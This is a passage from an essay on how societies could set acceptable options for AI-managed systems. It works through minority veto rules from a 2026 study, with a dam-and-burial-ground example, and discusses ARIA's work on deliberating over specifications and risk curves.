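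The opposite worry is that open-ended additions give every group a veto. Suppose each group along a river adds one clause, and each clause independently rules out a fifth of all possible plans. About 7% of the plans remain after 12 groups have added clauses, and about 0.1% after 30. Clauses can also contradict one another. If the village insists on a low reservoir and a town downstream needs a high one to prevent drought, no plan satisfies both, and the town runs out of water even though nobody chose that outcome. A group with a veto could also demand payment for giving it up, and the last group to agree could ask for almost everything the others stand to gain.

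But a group's veto can be limited. In the ARIA-funded study *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should permit when its members disagree. Each person ranks the options and says which are acceptable. The study builds on the economist Hervé Moulin's result that a group making up a share $s/n$ of the voters can be given the power to exclude at most the same share of the options without risking that none remain.

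In Dong and colleagues' basic rule, a group of $s$ out of $n$ voters can block an option if its members all find it unacceptable and all prefer more than a fraction $1 - s/n$ of the options to it. Suppose the village has a tenth of the region's voters, and two of the operator's 20 plans would flood the burial ground. The villagers can block a plan only if they all prefer more than 18 others to it. They can therefore block the worse of the two plans, because they prefer all 19 others to it, but they can't block the other, because they prefer only 18 to it.

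The study recommends a stronger rule, which compares the objectors with the people who accept the plan instead of with all voters. A group's guaranteed veto then covers a share

$$v(s) = \frac{s}{n-s}$$

of the options, for groups of up to half the voters. A tenth of the voters can exclude about 11% of the options, a quarter can exclude 33%, and half can exclude all of them. In the example, the villagers can now block both plans, even if everyone else accepts them. No option can pass without the approval of at least half the voters.

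The stronger rule's extra protection can leave no plan to choose. Suppose three equally large groups consider six plans, and each group rejects its own two worst plans, with no overlap. The stronger rule lets each group block both of the plans it rejects, so all six are blocked, although each plan was acceptable to two-thirds of the voters. The basic rule lets each group block only its worst plan, so three survive. Neither rule is clearly right, because an empty list is tolerable if doing nothing is safe, as it may be for a new dam, but not if the old dam is about to fail.

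Dong and colleagues also tested the rules on five datasets, including people's judgements of AI answers to ethical questions and of who should receive a kidney. In 50 of 319 elections about AI answers and 37 of 60 about kidneys, simple majority approval accepted some option that a minority could have blocked even with less than its normal veto power. The basic veto rule, by contrast, typically accepted at least one option in the kidney elections that fewer than a tenth of the voters approved. These results are good reasons to combine protection for minorities with a requirement for broad support, though the study assumes that people report their views honestly, and a group that knows the rule might exaggerate its objections.

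### Deliberation over specifications

Whoever lists the options for a vote has a good deal of power, because the voting rule takes that list as given. If the operator submits 40 plans, and ten of them flood the burial ground, the villagers can block at most four under the stronger rule, because it counts each plan separately. The operator could produce most of the ten just by changing the colour of the pump house. Counting only plans that differ in important ways would prevent this, but somebody would have to decide which differences are important.

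Dalrymple's ARIA programme tries to involve people before the options are fixed. Its 2024 call for proposals offered £3.4 million for research of up to 18 months on the social side of its systems. It asked for ways to help representative groups deliberate about specifications and acceptable risks, and for bargaining methods for differences that prove irreconcilable. Ammann's 2026 thesis adds tools that would help people express goals and requirements when their knowledge is tacit or incomplete. Of the remedies considered here, this approach has the best chance of finding values that nobody has named, because it gives people like Wood a reason to meet and compare experiences.

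It could also fail to do so if the organisers settle the vocabulary first. The 2024 call includes the societal risk curve, which engineers already use for nuclear power and aviation. The curve shows how often accidents of each size may occur, with size measured in deaths. A regulator can use it to accept a small accident once in a century and a large one only once in a million years. But a group that spends its weekend on such a curve will be discussing deaths, and the curve leaves out losses that kill nobody, such as the flooding of a graveyard. The call says that ARIA wants to adapt the curves for AI, which could include adding other kinds of loss.

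Whoever convenes the group also decides who belongs to it. The village's 1,000 people make up a tenth of a region of 10,000 but only 0.01% of a country of ten million. A random national panel of 100 would almost certainly include none of them, and a national vote under either of Dong and colleagues' rules would give them no usable veto over 20 plans. Bachmann and colleagues accept that some people's preferences may deserve more weight than others', and want a democratic process to set the weights. But that process needs weights too, so at some point a legislature or a court has to decide who takes part without first asking everyone. It seems reasonable to start by giving extra weight to the people whose homes and graves are in the path of the water, provided that the operator doesn't decide who qualifies.
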